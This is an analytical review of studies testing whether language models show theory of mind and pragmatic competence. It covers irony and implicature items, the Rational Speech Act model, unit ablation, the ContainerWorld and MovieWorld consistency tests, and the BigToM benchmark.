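In a test item, a father whose children are fighting in the back of the car says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here," and a model picks the answer that he doesn't want to listen to their arguments. This choice is evidence of theory of mind only if understanding the father requires thinking about his beliefs or intentions. Many researchers would take it as evidence of both theory of mind and pragmatic competence, but linguists and psychologists disagree about how often people think about a speaker's beliefs or intentions to understand such remarks.

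### Intentions and conventions

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it. In *At the heart of human communication*, Bambini and Lecce (2025) explain that he regarded the sentence as a cue to what the speaker intends to communicate. On this view, anyone who understands the father has recognised one of his intentions. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson went further and described pragmatics as a part of theory of mind that evolved for communication. *Reviving pragmatic theory of theory of mind* argues that pragmatics and theory of mind can't be separated.

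Bosco, Tirassa and Gabbatore (2018), in *Why Pragmatics and Theory of Mind Do Not (Completely) Overlap*, see pragmatics and theory of mind as distinct abilities that often work together. Some people with schizophrenia have trouble with implied meaning but no apparent problem with theory of mind, and studies of alcoholism and bulimia have found the reverse. Bosco et al. also point out that many studies measured theory of mind with questions about irony or indirect requests. If the same kind of question measures both abilities, a correlation between the scores is little evidence that the abilities are linked. The "strange stories" test of theory of mind has this problem because some of its stories are about irony and figures of speech.

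A proposal by Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos (2017), in *The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind*, helps explain the mixed evidence. Suppose a child sees a picture in which all the apples are in boxes, and a speaker says, "Some of the apples are in the boxes." To object, the child has to know that "all" would have been more informative and that speakers are expected to be informative. The child doesn't have to work out what the speaker knows, because both can see the picture. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos call this linguistic pragmatics. In studies they review, autistic children did as well as other children on such items.

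Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos say that social pragmatics, by contrast, does require theory of mind. In one story, David puts eggs into cake batter without removing the shells, and his father says, "What a clever boy you are, David!" A child who didn't consider what the father really thinks might conclude that he admires David's baking. But they don't assign "some" permanently to one category and irony to the other, because understanding "some" would also require theory of mind if the speaker had seen only a few of the apples.

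### A calculation for "some"

*Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) gives a mathematical model of how a listener might reason about a speaker. In one scenario, Laura receives three letters, looks at all of them, and says on the phone that some have checks inside. A listener will usually infer that not all of them do, which is a scalar implicature, although "some" would be literally true if all three did.

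In the Rational Speech Act model, the listener considers how likely Laura would be to choose this word in each possible situation:

P(situation | word) ∝ P(word | situation) × P(situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Laura, in turn, prefers words that would tell a literal-minded listener more:

P(word | situation) ∝ P(situation | word taken literally)^α

The number α measures how strongly the speaker prefers informative words. Suppose α is 1, she is choosing between "some" and "all", and the listener thinks it equally likely that two letters or all three contain checks, so the listener's belief in "not all" starts at 0.5.

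1. Taken literally, "some" leaves both situations possible, with a probability of 1/2 each. "All" leaves only three checks, with a probability of 1.
2. If there are two checks, "all" is false, so Laura always says "some".
3. If there are three, "some" has a weight of 1/2 and "all" has a weight of 1. She says "some" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.
4. On hearing "some", the listener's belief in "not all" becomes 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

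Another listener might simply have learned the rule that "some" means "not all". If a tester asks whether two or three letters contain checks, both listeners will say two. The tester can't tell from this answer which of them thought about Laura's choice of words. Asking how confident they are might not help either, because a higher α makes the reasoning listener more confident. With an α of 4, that listener's belief in "not all" rises to about 0.94.

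### When the speaker has seen only part

The two listeners give different answers if Laura has looked at only two of the letters. If both contain checks, she can't say "all", because she doesn't know about the third. If only one does, "all" is false. She will therefore say "some" whether there are two checks or three, so the listener can't tell from the word which it is. The listener who reasons about Laura keeps a belief of 0.5 in "not all", but the listener with the fixed rule still answers "two".

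Goodman and Stuhlmüller gave such scenarios to 50 people and had them divide $100 between the possible numbers of checks. When Laura had looked at all three letters, people bet much less on three checks than on two. When she had looked at only one or two letters, they didn't bet more on two checks than on three. This comparison left out trials in which people's bets about what Laura knew didn't match the scenario. Some people evidently thought she might have found out about the third letter in another way.

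A second experiment replaced "some" with numbers. When Laura had looked at two of the three letters and said that one had a check inside, people bet more on one check than on three, but not reliably more on one than on two. This makes sense because she must have seen one letter with a check and one without, and the third letter could be either. A listener who took "one" to mean "exactly one of the three" would have ruled out two checks.

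These results count against a fixed rule, but the first experiment still fits a longer rule, that "some" means "not all" if the speaker has looked at everything. To rule this out, as with Perner's rule about who watched an object move, a tester would need to vary how speakers gain or miss information. *The Cost of the Epistemic Step* notes that few studies have tested the effect of a speaker's knowledge, and that one of them found some support for a rival account in which grammar itself supplies "not all". On the EPITOME version of this test, GPT-3 often failed even when the speaker had seen everything.

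### Adults who don't take the speaker's view

Even people who can reason about a speaker don't always do so. *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations* (Katsos and Kissine, 2025) describes a game in which a listener sees four cards and a speaker sees only three. The speaker asks for "the card with pears". One card shows only pears, but the speaker can't see it. Another, which both can see, shows pears and something else. A listener who reasons only about the words will pick the pears-only card, since a speaker who wanted the other card would normally have mentioned the other item. A listener who considers what the speaker can see will pick the card visible to both.

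Most children aged 5 to 7 picked the card hidden from the speaker, although all had passed a false-belief task. Adults usually picked the card that both they and the speaker could see, but in 20–25% of their answers they ignored what the speaker could see. They rarely made this mistake in a control task that required taking the speaker's view but involved no implicature. In a pilot study where the speaker gave instructions live through a chat box, with more natural and polite wording, almost all adults took the speaker's view into account.

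Irony shows the same variation. In a story used in another experiment, Anaïs, who always does well, has a mental block during her final exam. She leaves her friend David a message saying the exam went smoothly. David doesn't know what happened, so he has no reason to think she is being ironic. But when people had to decide quickly how he would take the message, they tended to say he would hear it as ironic, relying on what they themselves knew. In a separate forced-choice task, people could tell ironic remarks from sincere ones by tone of voice or facial expression alone.

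Katsos and Kissine conclude that terms like "irony" and "implicature" describe how a speaker's words relate to the intended meaning, not a particular mental process. If they are right, a correct answer to an irony question is weak evidence that a model, or a person, attributed mental states to the speaker. A written question has no tone of voice, but it may contain cues that are just as easy to use, such as the clash between "fighting" and "pleasant".

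### Seven kinds of implied meaning

The item about the father comes from the study by Hu and colleagues, who compared seven models with 374 people. Besides irony, the study covered white lies, indirect requests, metaphors, jokes, remarks that break a rule of conversation, and pairs of sentences that may or may not form a coherent story. In one item, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." The intended meaning is that Jane doesn't want to discuss him. The literal answer is that she thinks the latte is the best in town. One distractor, which combines words from the story, is that the man makes unbelievable lattes.

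The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its best models were OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's Flan-T5 XL. Both scored well above chance on every task, and sometimes nearly as well as people. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did no better than chance. When the best models were wrong, they usually chose the literal meaning instead of a distractor, as people did. This suggests that their choices depended on what the words meant, and not just on which option shared vocabulary with the story.

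But other results suggest that the models relied on fairly simple cues. Removing the story lowered scores most for irony, and much less for metaphors and indirect requests, in both models and people. "I am getting cold" is such a common way of making a request that a listener hardly needs to know who said it or why. Hu and colleagues also scrambled the stories, and the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, though not on metaphor. Word order often determines who did what to whom, so a model that does well without it is probably not keeping careful track of the characters. Nobody gave the scrambled stories to people, who might also have guessed some of the answers.

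Hu and colleagues leave open two explanations for how models choose the intended meaning. The models may have no theory of mind and rely on low-level linguistic cues, in which case people might sometimes rely on such cues too. Or the models may have developed a rough version of theory of mind because it helps them predict text about people. Even then, they might not need it for these items, which were not designed to require it.

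### From short stories to television dialogue

Current models do much better on this material. In *PILAPS*, published in November 2026, Cao, Korhonen and Liu tested eight models on 165 short written items in English from the same collection. In the earlier study, text-davinci-002 had picked the right ending for a joke 55% of the time, whereas Gemini-3.5-Flash got every joke right in the new one. The items have been public for years, so some of them may have been in Gemini's training data.

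The more informative part of PILAPS uses longer exchanges from *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese comedy *My Own Swordsman*. The table gives average scores in English for humour, irony and remarks that break a rule of conversation. Each item has four or five options.

| | Short written items | Television dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 98.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.1% | 70.6% |
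| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67.9% | 40.6% |
| Native speakers | not tested | 76.7% |

All eight models did worse on the dialogue than on the short stories, in both languages. A high score on short stories is therefore a poor guide to how well a model follows a conversation. A reader of dialogue may have to combine several people's remarks and infer from hints what a story written for a test would state outright.

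Gemini nevertheless beat the native speakers on all three kinds of English item. This is impressive, but there were only 60 items and ten native speakers, and the models may have already known the scenes, because *The Big Bang Theory* is a very popular show. Cao and colleagues replaced the characters' names and shortened the scenes, but otherwise kept the original lines. The right answer to each humour item was the actual punchline, so a model could have remembered it. The native speakers picked the original punchline only 66% of the time, perhaps because they sometimes preferred a different joke. On the other hand, the scores may understate what the models with built-in reasoning can do, because Cao and colleagues turned it off or limited it.

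Literal readings made up a larger share of models' errors than of people's. In the Chinese irony items, 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of people's, although people made only about 20 errors in all. Telling models to think about the speaker's mental state reduced the share of errors that were literal but did not consistently raise accuracy. In the short written items, for example, errors shifted from the literal meaning to other wrong answers. A model can therefore avoid the literal meaning without working out what the speaker meant.

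### Inferring what a speaker believes

Some implied meanings are about beliefs. If Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", a listener will usually infer that Paul thinks Julian does. The inference is weaker if Paul says "think" instead of "know", or if Julian seems unlikely to dance salsa. Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o respond to these differences. The models read a fact about Julian, such as that he is Cuban or that he is German, and then Paul's question. They rated, from 0 to 1, how certain Paul was that Julian dances salsa, rather than choosing from a list of answers.

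All three models gave higher ratings when the fact made salsa more likely, though the effect was small for GPT-4. Pan and Bergen then compared the models with a Rational Speech Act model that explicitly represents the speaker's belief. For questions with "know" and "think", this model predicted people's ratings better than any of the GPT models did. Adding its predictions to a GPT model's ratings improved the fit to the human data, but adding the GPT ratings to its predictions did not. Pan and Bergen suggest that explicit representations of belief might be necessary for human-like inferences of this kind.

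The comparison favours the Rational Speech Act model, because researchers had set three of its parameters using human ratings for these two verbs, while the GPT models received only a prompt. On average, GPT-4's ratings for "know" were about the same as people's, while the Rational Speech Act model's were 0.14 higher. For "think", the Rational Speech Act model's ratings were 0.22 higher than people's, and the GPT models' were between 0.16 and 0.25 lower. The Rational Speech Act model's advantage was therefore more in predicting how people's ratings rose and fell than in predicting their average level. GPT-4 may also have learned to represent beliefs, although nobody programmed explicit beliefs into it.

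### Disabling the units that respond to beliefs

Researchers have to look inside models to find out whether they use the same internal processes for theory of mind and pragmatics. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, February 2026) compares two hypotheses: functional integration, in which the two kinds of task share a substantial part of the computation, and functional specialisation, in which models handle them by different means.

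The study began with three predictions about scores and tested them on 48 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. All the questions were multiple-choice and came from 22 sets on theory of mind and 16 on pragmatics.

- **Models that do well on one kind of task should do well on the other.** The correlation was 0.68.
- **Knowing which kind of task a question set belongs to shouldn't help to predict a model's score.** The researchers found no difference between the two kinds, after allowing for such things as the model's size and training.
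- **Theory-of-mind scores should predict pragmatic scores better than general language ability does.** They did, when two tests of grammar and logical inference between sentences served as the measure of language ability.

These results fit functional integration but are weak evidence for it. The estimate behind the second result was so uncertain that a large difference could have gone undetected. Both kinds of task in the third result often involve reading a short story about people and choosing an answer, unlike grammar tests. Models that are good at following stories would do well on both, even if they don't represent anyone's beliefs.

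The other experiments, on 20 of the models, use a method from neuroscience. Researchers find the brain regions involved in theory of mind by comparing brain activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during stories about outdated photographs. Tsvilodub and colleagues made a similar comparison using the individual numbers, or units, that each layer of a language model produces. In one pair of items, Nora means to offer Ben half of €20, but a glitch changes the offer to €1 and Ben angrily rejects it. The question in one item is what Ben believes about Nora (that she is trying to cheat him), and the question in the other is how much money he will have (none). Both items use the same story, so differences in a unit's activity must come from the question and the answer options.

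The procedure has four steps:

1. Record every unit's activity just before the model answers.
2. Select the units whose activity differs reliably between belief items and control items, up to 1% of all units.
3. Set those units to zero and test the model again.
4. For comparison, set the same number of the least responsive units to zero instead.

If theory of mind and pragmatics share units, disabling the selected units should harm both abilities but not language in general. The table shows the results across all models and selection methods. The estimates come from a statistical model and are not percentage points. A larger number means a larger drop, or a larger difference between drops.

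| Prediction | Estimate (95% interval) | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind scores drop | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Yes |
| They drop more than with the comparison units | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Yes |
| Pragmatic scores drop | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Yes |
| They drop more than with the comparison units | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Yes |
| General language scores do not reliably drop | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Yes |
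| Pragmatic scores drop more than general language scores | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | No |

By these estimates, disabling units that hardly responded to beliefs did about three-quarters as much damage to both abilities as disabling the selected units. The selected units seem to matter for both, but not very much. It is also unclear whether they matter more for pragmatics than for language in general, since the general language scores may have dropped too.

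The results also depended on how the researchers selected the units. Units that responded to false beliefs, or to beliefs in economic games, mattered more than the comparison units for both abilities. Units that responded to communicative intentions did not, although they should have been the most relevant to pragmatics. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling.

Theory of mind and pragmatics may share a simpler ability, keeping track of the people and objects in a text. In follow-up tests, disabling the selected units harmed the models' ability to track objects about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. A model has to know where Sean's book is to answer a question about his beliefs, and it has to know who is fighting to recognise the father's irony. The shared units may therefore do this tracking instead of representing beliefs. The paper describes its evidence for functional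 integration as suggestive, which seems fair.

### Choosing a meaning and finding the words

Pragmatic competence also includes producing appropriate remarks, which a choice among four interpretations doesn't test. The calculation about Laura allowed only the words "some" and "all", but a real speaker can say almost anything. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, address this by having language models propose the alternatives. Their July 2026 framework, SAGE, combines a language model's suggestions and judgements with reasoning steps the researchers wrote.

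One SAGE program finds a description that picks out a single object. Suppose the target is a small red ball, next to a large red ball and a small blue one. A language model might propose "the red ball". It then checks whether this is true of each object, and ordinary code calculates that the description rules out one of the two others. Because the large red ball still fits, the program prompts the language model for more detail, and "the small red ball" rules out both. Other SAGE programs interpret unusual phrasing and conversational implicatures.

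The language models were good at proposing alternatives but less reliable at evaluating them, especially when this required technical rather than intuitive judgement. A multiple-choice test can't measure how well a model proposes alternatives, because the test supplies them. But the researchers supplied the reasoning steps here, so the success of a SAGE program doesn't show that a language model would choose the right words by itself.

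The evidence on models working alone is mixed. Pan and Bergen cite a 2024 study by Mingyue Jian and N. Siddharth, which suggests that language models don't choose words as the speaker in the Rational Speech Act framework would. They also cite Gaia Carenini and colleagues, who found that GPT2-XL interpreted metaphors much as the framework's listener would. The studies used different tasks, so they don't show that models interpret language better than they produce it. In people, though, understanding implied meaning and expressing it do seem to depend on different things. Bambini and Lecce describe a study of seven clinical groups in which theory of mind was related to understanding but not to expression.

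Free-text tests of interpretation fall somewhere between choosing a listed meaning and deciding what to say. GPT-3's results on the strange stories and GPT-4's on hints showed that these models could often state an intended meaning without seeing it in a list. But explaining another person's hint is easier in one respect than giving one, because the speaker has already decided what to say and how much to leave out.

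### What a correct choice shows about pragmatic competence

A correct choice can be good evidence that a model recognises implied meaning, even if it is no evidence of theory of mind. A person who takes "some" to mean "not all" by convention, or recognises irony from tone of voice, has still understood the speaker. It would be unreasonable to deny a model pragmatic competence for using cues that we accept in people. The sceptic's argument is much weaker against claims about pragmatics than against claims about belief attribution.

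The cues must still lead to the right answer when the situation changes. In Hu and colleagues' irony items, the literal answer is always wrong. A model that avoided it and ruled out the irrelevant answer about the birthday would have a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two. A better test would also include a version in which the children are asleep and the father means what he says. The indirect requests in EPITOME were a test of this kind, and GPT-3 failed it.

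A model that passed both versions, in unfamiliar stories and long conversations, would have shown that it can tell when a speaker means something other than the literal words and identify the intended meaning. Gemini-3.5-Flash's scores on television dialogue are fairly strong evidence that it can do this in English, provided it wasn't relying on memorised scripts. They are much weaker evidence that it would know when to use irony itself or notice mid-conversation that someone had missed its hint.

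## Whether answers agree across scenarios

In most studies so far, testers counted right answers. The total doesn't show whether a model got each kind of story right for a different reason. A cross-scenario test checks whether a model's answers agree across situations that share a logical structure but differ in content.

### Why a theory should carry over

In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) distinguish a theory of mind from the models of particular situations that people build with it. They compare it to electromagnetism, a theory that someone can use to analyse many different circuits, though no single circuit diagram is the theory. The rules of tic-tac-toe are not part of a theory of mind, but a person can combine the two to predict a player's next move.

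If beliefs, desires and costs are related in the same way in two situations, the theory should give the same answer in both. Suppose a woman believes that the easy option offers only what she dislikes and the harder one offers what she likes. If the extra effort is worth it to her, she will take the harder option, whether she is choosing a snack or a film.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, set out three requirements:

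- Coherence means predicting actions by combining beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way.
- Abstractness means applying the same principles to different kinds of situation, whatever their surface details.
- Consistency means using one causal model both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions, so that the two sets of answers fit together.

A model could meet all three without resembling people. For example, a model that expected everyone to seek out what they dislike, in every situation and in both directions, would have a theory of mind by this standard, even though the theory would be inaccurate.

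### Fruit and films

In ContainerWorld, a character such as Jason stands next to a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner of the room, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about each container, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. The model has to predict which container he will open.

In MovieWorld, he is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. Every case in one world has a counterpart in the other, as in this example:

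| | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| What Jason likes | Apples | Action films |
| What he dislikes | Oranges | Romances |
| What he believes about the near option | The box has only oranges | The early film is a romance |
| What he believes about the far option | The basket has apples | The late film is an action film |
| What he should do | Cross the room to the basket | Wait for the late film |

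Each world has nine possible pairs of beliefs, three sets of likes and dislikes, and nine possible pairs of actual contents, which makes 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 cases. The actual contents should not affect the prediction, since Jason can't see them. He has a false belief about at least one container in 216 of the 243 cases.

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of several simple programs. The "human-like" program combines beliefs, desires and effort. It predicts that Jason will choose the far option only if he believes that the near one has nothing he likes and the far one has something he likes. Each of the other programs leaves out one or two of these factors. If GPT-4o's predictions had best matched those of the program that ignores effort, for example, that would have suggested the model understood beliefs and desires but not effort.

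### How well GPT-4o matched the programs

The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with each program.

| What the program uses | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and costs | 87.2% | 60.1% |
| Desires and costs | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| Costs only | 74.1% | 45.3% |
| Beliefs and desires | 28.0% | 25.1% |
| Beliefs only, or desires only | 0% | 0% |

The programs without costs often give no basis for choosing between the two options, which probably explains their very low figures. The human-like program was the best match in both worlds, and Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o may have a coherent theory of mind.

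The 87.2% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the human-like program picks the near box in 207 of the 243 cases, and a model that always said "box" would agree with it 85.2% of the time. The other 36 cases, in which Jason should cross the room, are more informative. The program that uses only costs always picks the box and agrees with GPT-4o 74.1% of the time, so GPT-4o must have picked the box in 74.1% of cases. From the two agreement rates, we can calculate that GPT-4o sent Jason to the basket in 34 of those 36 cases, which is good evidence that it took his beliefs and desires into account.

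By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o was right in all 36 MovieWorld cases in which Jason should wait for the late film. But it also answered that he would wait in 97 of the 207 cases in which the human-like program predicted he would see the early one.

Muchovej and colleagues tested abstractness by correlating the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned in one world with those it assigned to the matching cases in the other. They did this for predictions of Jason's actions and for inferences from his actions to his beliefs, his desires or both.

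| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| His action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| His beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| His desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| His beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Muchovej and colleagues expected a model with an abstract theory of mind to show correlations close to 1 across scenarios, and they conclude that GPT-4o does not have such a theory. The result for beliefs is a partial exception.

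The very low figure for desires may be partly due to the questions. The researchers paired every set of beliefs with both actions, even when the action made no sense. In some questions, Jason believes that the box next to him has both fruits but walks to the basket anyway. In 45 of the 162 desire questions, no set of likes and dislikes would explain his action under the human-like rules. An abstract theory should still treat matching questions alike, but it is less clear what a sensible answer to these questions would be.

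### Whether waiting is a cost

Walking 50 steps and waiting an extra 85 minutes are very different inconveniences, but they don't have to be equal for the test to work. Each only has to be unpleasant enough to decide Jason's choice between options that are otherwise equally good, but not so unpleasant that he would choose something he dislikes to avoid it.

Whether GPT-4o treats waiting as a drawback matters a great deal, because in 171 of the 243 cases both options offer something Jason likes or neither does, and a shorter wait is the only reason to choose the early film. At least 61 of GPT-4o's 97 disagreements in MovieWorld must be among these cases, because there are only 36 others in which the program picks the early film. GPT-4o may have assumed that a visitor to a film festival doesn't mind waiting, or that five minutes is too little time to find the right screen. By Chandra and colleagues'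 distinction, these assumptions fall outside theory of mind because they are about festivals rather than minds. *Understanding Large Language Models* similarly treats a poor grasp of transparent bags as separate from theory of mind when it explains failures on altered stories.

A single assumption like this could lower the correlation a lot. GPT-4o chose the far option in 63 cases in ContainerWorld and 133 in MovieWorld. Even if the 133 had included the counterparts of all 63, so that the only difference between the worlds was a greater willingness to wait, its choices would have correlated at only 0.54. The reported 0.48 is based on probabilities instead of choices, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But we would expect a correlation of about 0.5 from a model that used the same theory in both worlds and treated waiting as little trouble.

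The two worlds also differ in whether someone can choose just one part of a combination. If Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges, a box with both is fine because he can take an apple, but he can't take only the action out of an action-romance. Someone who dislikes romance might reasonably skip the early action-romance and wait for a pure action film, and someone who likes both might wait for the film that combines them. This difference affects 36 of the 243 cases, so it can't explain all 97 disagreements, but it means the worlds are not quite logically equivalent.

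A fairer test would first ask the model how much Jason minds the walk and the wait, then judge its predictions against those answers. It would also replace the action-romance with something that works like a mixed box, such as a ticket for a choice of two films.

### What people would score

It is hard to say how high the correlations should have been, because the human-like program is a set of rules and the study had no human participants to compare with GPT-4o. Suppose a person follows the human-like rules in both worlds but slips at random on 10% of the cases in each. In each world, she will choose the far option correctly about 32 times and by mistake about 21 times. Because the mistakes fall on different cases in the two worlds, her choices will correlate at only about 0.47. GPT-4o's errors in MovieWorld were too one-sided to be random slips, but the example shows that even a person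 with a perfectly abstract theory might have a correlation far below 1.

People might also reason differently about fruit and films. Chandra and colleagues describe a long dispute about whether any single "theory" could cover all the social situations people understand. Considering every option in a full model of another mind takes a lot of computation, and *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) cites proposals that people use simpler strategies instead. If they do, their answers may not agree perfectly across situations either. A low correlation would then count against GPT-4o having a theory in the strict sense, but wouldn't distinguish it from people. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring human performance whenever possible instead of assuming that it would be nearly perfect, and this advice applies to correlations as much as to scores.

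### Working backwards from an action

The consistency test avoids several of these problems because it compares GPT-4o's answers only with each other. Suppose Jason believes that the late film is a romance and goes to see it, and GPT-4o infers that he likes action films. That inference is odd but consistent if GPT-4o also predicts that an action fan with the same belief would go to the late film.

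Muchovej and colleagues checked this in two ways. The stricter check uses Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer, given its own predictions. For desires, the rule is

P(desire | action, belief) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(desire)

Suppose Jason believes that the box has oranges and the basket has apples, and he walks to the basket. GPT-4o might give this action a probability of 0.95 if he likes only apples, 0.10 if he likes both fruits and 0.05 if he likes only oranges (these numbers are invented). If all three desires were equally likely at the start, GPT-4o should now infer an 86% probability (0.95/1.10) that he likes only apples. The correlation between GPT-4o's actual inferences and those calculated this way was well below 1.

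The more lenient check accepts any inference that would lead GPT-4o to predict the action it had just explained. The table shows how often inferences passed this check.

| What GPT-4o inferred | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Desires | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| Beliefs and desires together | 55.6% | 88.9% |

In the last row, a random combination of beliefs and desires would reproduce Jason's action 50% of the time, because he chooses the near option in half of those questions and the far one in the other half. GPT-4o was hardly better than chance in ContainerWorld, the world where its predictions looked most human. There were only 18 such questions in each world, but the result is the best evidence in the study against GPT-4o using a single causal model. With such a model, it would have made the same assumption about the effort of walking when predicting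 Jason's actions and when explaining them.

Muchovej and colleagues go further and describe GPT-4o's predictions and inferences as unrelated. This seems too strong for MovieWorld, where the inferences reproduced the action more than 80% of the time.

### One causal structure in 200 stories

Muchovej and colleagues examined many combinations of beliefs and desires in only two settings. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) did roughly the opposite with an earlier benchmark, BigToM, which they presented in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. They wrote one causal template in which a character wants something, forms a belief about an object, and then sees or misses an event that changes the object. They had GPT-4 fill in the template 200 times and made 25 versions of each story, for a total of 5,000 items.

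In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The tester can vary whether Noor sees the swap and can ask what she believes or what she will do. Other items give the character's action and ask for the belief behind it. In one, a pearl diver named Mei spots a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, revealing that there is no pearl, and swims away. Mei then dives down to collect the oyster, so she presumably still believes that it has a pearl.

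Each question has two possible answers. Gandhi and colleagues gave credit for a false-belief item only if the model also got the true-belief version right. The table shows how the March 2023 version of GPT-4 did when the prompt had no worked example and the stories didn't state the character's first belief outright.

| What GPT-4 had to infer | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
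| The belief, from what the character saw | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| The action, from what the character saw | 98% | 81% | 79% |
| The belief, from what the character did | 86% | 53% | 40% |

GPT-4 was much worse at working backwards from an action, but people also struggled with these questions, scoring 82% on true beliefs and 72% on false ones. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to real uncertainty, since a character may have found out about the change in some way the story doesn't mention. A gap between the two directions therefore doesn't by itself show that a model uses a different theory for each. The tester also has to check whether the model's inference fits its own predictions, as Muchovej and colleagues did when they found an inconsistency.

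The story's wording also affected the scores. When the story stated the character's first belief outright, GPT-4's score on the last kind of question fell from 86% to 62% for true beliefs and rose from 53% to 77% for false ones. It seems to have relied on the stated belief, even when the character's actions showed that she had changed her mind.

GPT-4 wrote the stories, which could have given it an advantage, but it did about as well on a set written by Claude 2 and outscored Claude 2 on that set. The template the stories share is a more serious limitation. Every model improved when the prompt included one example with its reasoning written out, and Gandhi and colleagues warn that copying the example's pattern is enough to solve most items. Success on 200 stories about seeing or missing a change is also little evidence of whether a model can weigh a desire against a cost.

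Hu and colleagues praise BigToM and an earlier benchmark called AGENT for testing one principle in different situations. In AGENT, a model may learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. In the test scene, the model should predict that the character will go through a hole in a barrier. A stronger test for language models would combine this idea with the 243 matched cases, using a dozen or more worlds with different kinds of cost. If GPT-4o's answers agreed across eleven worlds and differed only in MovieWorld, something peculiar to films would probably explain the difference.

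### Newer models

In November 2024, Muchovej and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May of that year. They expect other models to perform similarly because, they argue, language models have trouble recovering causal models from statistical patterns. No one seems to have published a rerun on a current model to test this prediction. Unlike GPT-4o, newer models reason at length before answering, and that reasoning might help them notice that two problems have the same structure.

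Indirect evidence on newer models is mixed. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had GPT-5 play two games against programs that tried to predict its moves. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect, and GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In the other, a version of rock, paper, scissors, it did better than people and adapted to opponents that reasoned one or two steps ahead. This is some evidence that GPT-5 can anticipate others in more than one setting, but the games don't have matching cases, so they can't show whether it used the same principles in both. In tests by de Haan and colleagues, Claude did well on misleading labels but not on transparent containers, which is not what we would expect if it applied a single principle about what people learn by looking.

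Even if a model's answers agreed perfectly across scenarios, the principle behind them might not be about minds, because Sahin and colleagues found similar internal processing in tasks about beliefs, photographs and computer code.

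## What the mechanisms inside models show

Sahin and colleagues made that finding by changing numbers inside a model while it answered a question. Experiments like this can distinguish between explanations that predict the same choice. One model might pick "box" because that is usually the answer in stories where somebody leaves, and another because it has recorded where Sean last saw the book. If a researcher alters that record, the answer should change only in a model that uses it. Povinelli and Vonk couldn't do this with chimpanzees, so they could only add another control.

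### Patching and steering

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Each layer also has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Sean's story, a head might copy information about the box to the end of the passage, where the model predicts the next word. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the main model in Sahin's study, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, for a total of 1,920.

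Activation patching tests how a component affects a model's answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's output from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose the researcher copies an attention head's output from the run in which Sean misses the move into the run in which he watches it. If "box" becomes more likely, the head's output carries something that affects the answer. This is better evidence than a correlation between the head's activity and Sean's belief, because a model may contain information that doesn't affect its answers.

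Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, usually the average difference between its activations on two kinds of prompt. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did this with their "think" vector.

Neither method shows what the information is about. An attention head that matters when Sean's belief is out of date might matter when anything is out of date, so researchers need a comparison task that doesn't involve anyone's mental states.

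### The false-photograph control

Debbie Zaitchik's photograph task is such a comparison. Sally's picture of the ball goes out of date, just as her belief does. According to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, typically developing children find the photograph task as hard as the false-belief task. They may therefore be struggling with the conflict between past and present rather than with beliefs. Children with autism, and deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, tend to pass the photograph task but struggle with false beliefs.

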